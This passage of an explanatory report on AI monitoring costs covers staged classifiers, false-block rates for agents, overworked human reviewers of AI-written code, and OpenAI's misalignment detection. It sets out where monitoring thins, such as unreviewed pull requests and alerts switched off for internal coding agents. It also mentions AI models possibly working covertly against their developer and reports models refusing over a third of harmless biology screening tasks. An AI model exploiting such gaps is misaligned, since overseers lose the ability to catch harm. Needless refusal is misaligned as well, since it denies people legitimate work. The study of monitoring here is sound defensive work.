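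Checking in stages accounts for part of the saving. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate version whose first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second stage would have used on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. This version cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with a single classifier that read every conversation, but the updated second-stage classifier would have cut it by a factor of three without any staging.

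The final version has a first stage that uses even less compute, a probe that looks for warning signs in Claude's internal activity as it writes. Claude has to compute this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, according to *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, a summary from the United Nations University. The whole system uses a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. That classifier used about 50% more than the first generation, so the final version uses about 1/27 as much as the first generation, which roughly fits the fall from 23.7% to 1%.

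Even a low rate of wrongly blocked actions matters more for agents than for chatbots, because one task can involve hundreds of actions. If a monitor wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless actions, a task of 100 actions would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrong block. If it wrongly blocked 1%, the chance would be about 63%.

Anthropic measured all these figures itself, including the refusal rates, and nobody has independently checked them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but reviewers assess a paper's argument and don't normally have access to a company's traffic.

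Rates in specialist work can also be much higher than the average over ordinary traffic. *BioFirewall* (2026), which did not come from a model developer, asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37.6% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 6.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, declined none of them, but it also cleared every toxin. A biology company that used Sonnet 5 as its trusted monitor could find that over a third of its harmless work needed a second check. Haiku 4.5 would delay almost none of that work, but it would miss the toxins.

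### How much can people review?

Engineers have less time for a monitor's alarms as agents write more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output with AI. In April 2026 the company's average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), 2.09 times the monthly baseline of 21.2 from early 2025.

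The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If a company sends its engineers twice as many alarms, they may likewise approve twice as many flagged actions without scrutinizing any more of them.

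The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But it is little evidence about sabotage, because the company wouldn't reverse a harmful change if nobody had noticed the harm. He and his colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI tool spending, so its growth in output is probably larger than most companies would see.

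The company's bills also allow a rough estimate of what a copy might cost as a monitor. Spending on the coding agent Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. If a copy could check a pull request for a fifth of that, as in the invented example, each check would cost about $4, which an engineer on $100 an hour earns in under three minutes.

Other studies suggest that ordinary code review is an unreliable way to catch what a monitor misses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those written without AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. People had reviewed only about half of that group's work even before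 such agents came into use, so agents explain only part of the gap. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment.

AI code reviewers now do much of this work, but their accuracy is poorly understood, and He and colleagues describe them as "only beginning to be evaluated". The important figure for a company is their precision, the share of their warnings that are correct. At 50% precision, engineers read two warnings for each real problem, and at 5% they read twenty.

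People also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments suggested that this happens mostly because people become more willing to answer that nothing is there. Reading code is different from searching images, so the effect may be larger or smaller for engineers.

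Monitors reduce this problem by raising the share of harmful actions in what people read. In the invented example, 0.1% of all actions are harmful, compared with 6% of those the weak monitor flags at its original threshold. If the first stage passes 5% of actions to the second, and engineers read only the actions that both stages flag, about 14% of what they read is harmful. Mixing planted tests in among the alarms would raise the share further.

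### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system that runs cheap checks first and more thorough ones afterwards. But *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for running language models, cites OpenAI's remark that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's tool use for outside customers has a significant computing cost.

People's time seems to be the tighter limit. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that false alarms stop OpenAI from alerting its staff around the clock about most activity. Only alerts about training its most advanced models can wake staff at night. Most other alerts arrive during working hours, and alerts about internal coding agents are switched off. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that, for outside customers, the system can pause a conversation and give the user information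 to review, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers.

OpenAI also has the later stages examine a random 5% of the activity that the first stage doesn't flag. In the invented example, this would raise the average cost from 0.15 to about 0.20 and catch less than 1% more of the harm. The sample is more useful for measuring what the first stage misses. But a company with 10,000 actions a day would find a missed harmful action only about once every two weeks, so the method suits developers with a lot of traffic.

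In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna. As Diario TI notes, OpenAI had tuned the monitors' instructions for Sol, which explains some of the difference, and it did not publish the catch rates. Without those rates, outsiders can't work out how much extra harm a company would catch by paying for one model over another.

These results also come from the developer itself, but outsiders will soon be able to examine some of them. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations whose access can include its monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could work against the company covertly and whether its safeguards would detect it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.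 OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.
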